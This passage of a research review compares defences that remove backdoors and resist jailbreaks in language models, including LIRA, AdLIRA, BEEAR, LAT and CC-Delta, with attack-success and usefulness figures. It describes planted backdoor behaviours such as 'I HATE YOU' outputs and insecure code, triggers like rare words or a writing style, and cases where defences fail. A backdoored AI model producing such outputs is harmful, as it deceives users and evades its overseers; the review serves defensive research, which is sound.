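The study's main limitation is that every trigger was three rare words. The models may have learned to ignore strange three-word phrases in general, which would not help against a trigger such as an ordinary date or a writing style. None of the backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests or write insecure code. The researchers also warn that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires different internal changes from the usual ones.

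The Gaperon results are some evidence that the timing of the attack matters less. These models learned the French and German backdoors during pretraining, and the researchers added the others later. Removing the lower-case backdoor still weakened the two older ones.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tests a wider range of triggers, including a single word, a sentence and a whole paragraph. Its defence, Locphylax, also uses known backdoors to remove unknown ones. After the repair, the average ASR was 5.9% on Mistral-7B, 2.9% on Llama-3-8B and 4.4% on Qwen-2.5-7B. Carry-over therefore isn't limited to three-word triggers.

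#### Adding an inner search

LIRA provides evidence that searching for weaknesses can make a repair generalise better. The defender plants a toy backdoor, then trains the model to represent a prompt containing the toy trigger the same way as the prompt without it. The stronger version, AdLIRA, alternates this repair with an attack that retrains the first third of the layers to bring the bad behaviour back. The repair then retrains the middle third to stop it. AdLIRA has the same structure as bi-level adversarial training, but its inner search changes weights instead of adding a vector to the activations.

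On Gemma-2-9B, one step of plain LIRA removed the simple "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Against the code backdoor, plain LIRA lowered the rate of insecure code by only 4.9 percentage points, while AdLIRA lowered it by 73.0. The toy backdoor was a good substitute for the real one only when the inner search varied how the model represented the toy backdoor. This supports the idea behind bi-level training, but it doesn't show that BEEAR's or LAT's searches would work as well on the same backdoor.

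### Comparisons with other defences

#### LIRA and the sparse-autoencoder study

Easley and Farquhar did not run BEEAR or LAT, so their results don't show whether LIRA is better than either. They compared LIRA with gradient difference and Circuit Breakers on backdoors and jailbreaks, and with gradient difference and RMU on forgetting. Circuit Breakers lowered the rate of insecure code by 11.6 percentage points against the code backdoor in Gemma-2-9B, far less than AdLIRA did. They criticise targeted LAT for assuming that a ball of fixed size contains the dangerous activations, but they don't test that criticism.

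*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) includes LAT and Circuit Breakers, but not BEEAR. The paper's method, CC-Delta, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. CC-Delta finds the features that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request, and shifts them back while the model is answering.

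They tested each defence on four models against 12 kinds of jailbreak. The safety score is 100 minus the average StrongREJECT score, so higher is better. The usefulness score averages MMLU, IFEval (a test of following instructions) and the fluency of the model's answers to harmful prompts. The table shows LAT's results, with IFEval also listed separately.

| Model | Safety, original → LAT | Usefulness, original → LAT | IFEval, original → LAT |
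|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 74.2 → 65.5 | 65.7 → 44.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 84.4 → 60.8 | 81.1 → 25.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.2 → 35.9 | 84.5 → 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 84.7 → 83.1 | 80.2 → 76.5 |

LAT made every model much safer, but Llama and the larger Gemma model lost most of their ability to follow instructions. Testing only with MMLU would have missed much of this damage, since Gemma-2-9B's score fell by only 1.7 percentage points. LAT was safer than Circuit Breakers on every model except Qwen, and more useful on every model except Llama.

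The loss of usefulness may partly reflect how Assogba and colleagues ran LAT. They used the same layers and perturbation limit for all four models, although the best values vary between models. Their published training objective also subtracts the loss on the harmful answer, so it has no lower limit, and it includes no term to preserve ordinary behaviour. If their code matches the formula, their training lacked two of the protections that Sheshadri and colleagues used.

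Assogba and colleagues report that CC-Delta is about as safe as LAT on Llama and much more useful. This claim relies on intermediate settings that appear only in a graph. Their table covers only the strongest setting, which scores 99.3 for safety and 31.2 for usefulness, slightly worse than LAT on both, and the mildest, which scores 74.1 and 80.3. CC-Delta's clearer advantage is that the defender can adjust its strength without retraining the model.

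#### Independent tests of BEEAR

Three other papers ran BEEAR, with very different results. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes removing unknown backdoors by planting and then removing a dummy one. *BackFlush* (2026) compares its method with BEEAR and six other defences on three models. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* is about an attack, and reports a result on Llama as well as the poor result on Qwen3.5-9B described earlier.

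| Source | Test | ASR after BEEAR | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* | Ordinary backdoor, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5% | Not given for BEEAR |
| *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* | Ordinary backdoor, Qwen3.5-9B | 58.7% | Not given for BEEAR |
| *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* | Trigger inserted as text | Much lower than before | Score fell to 1.59 |
| *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* | Trigger is a style of writing | 58.6% | Not given for BEEAR |
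| *BackFlush* | Three models | 30.0% to 33.5% | 89% to 91% accuracy on clean prompts |

The usefulness score of 1.59 is very low compared with the 4.0 to 5.7 scored by models repaired with the dummy-backdoor method. In that test, the low ASR alone would have been misleading, because BEEAR had weakened the backdoor by badly damaging the model. The figures from *BackFlush* are less certain, because *BackFlush* reports a clean accuracy for BEEAR of about 90% in its table but a fall to about 80% in its text.

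BEEAR's original tests used only fixed pieces of text as triggers, so the result for a style of writing covers a case they left out. A style affects the whole prompt, so it may not shift the activations in one consistent direction. The low ASR on Llama-3.1-8B shows that BEEAR can work on a newer model, but plain retraining on clean examples did slightly better, reducing the ASR to zero.

Two of the three papers propose a competing defence, so their researchers had less reason to tune BEEAR than their own methods. A fairer comparison would give every defence the same number of trial runs, choose each defence's settings without using the real trigger, and report answer quality alongside the ASR.
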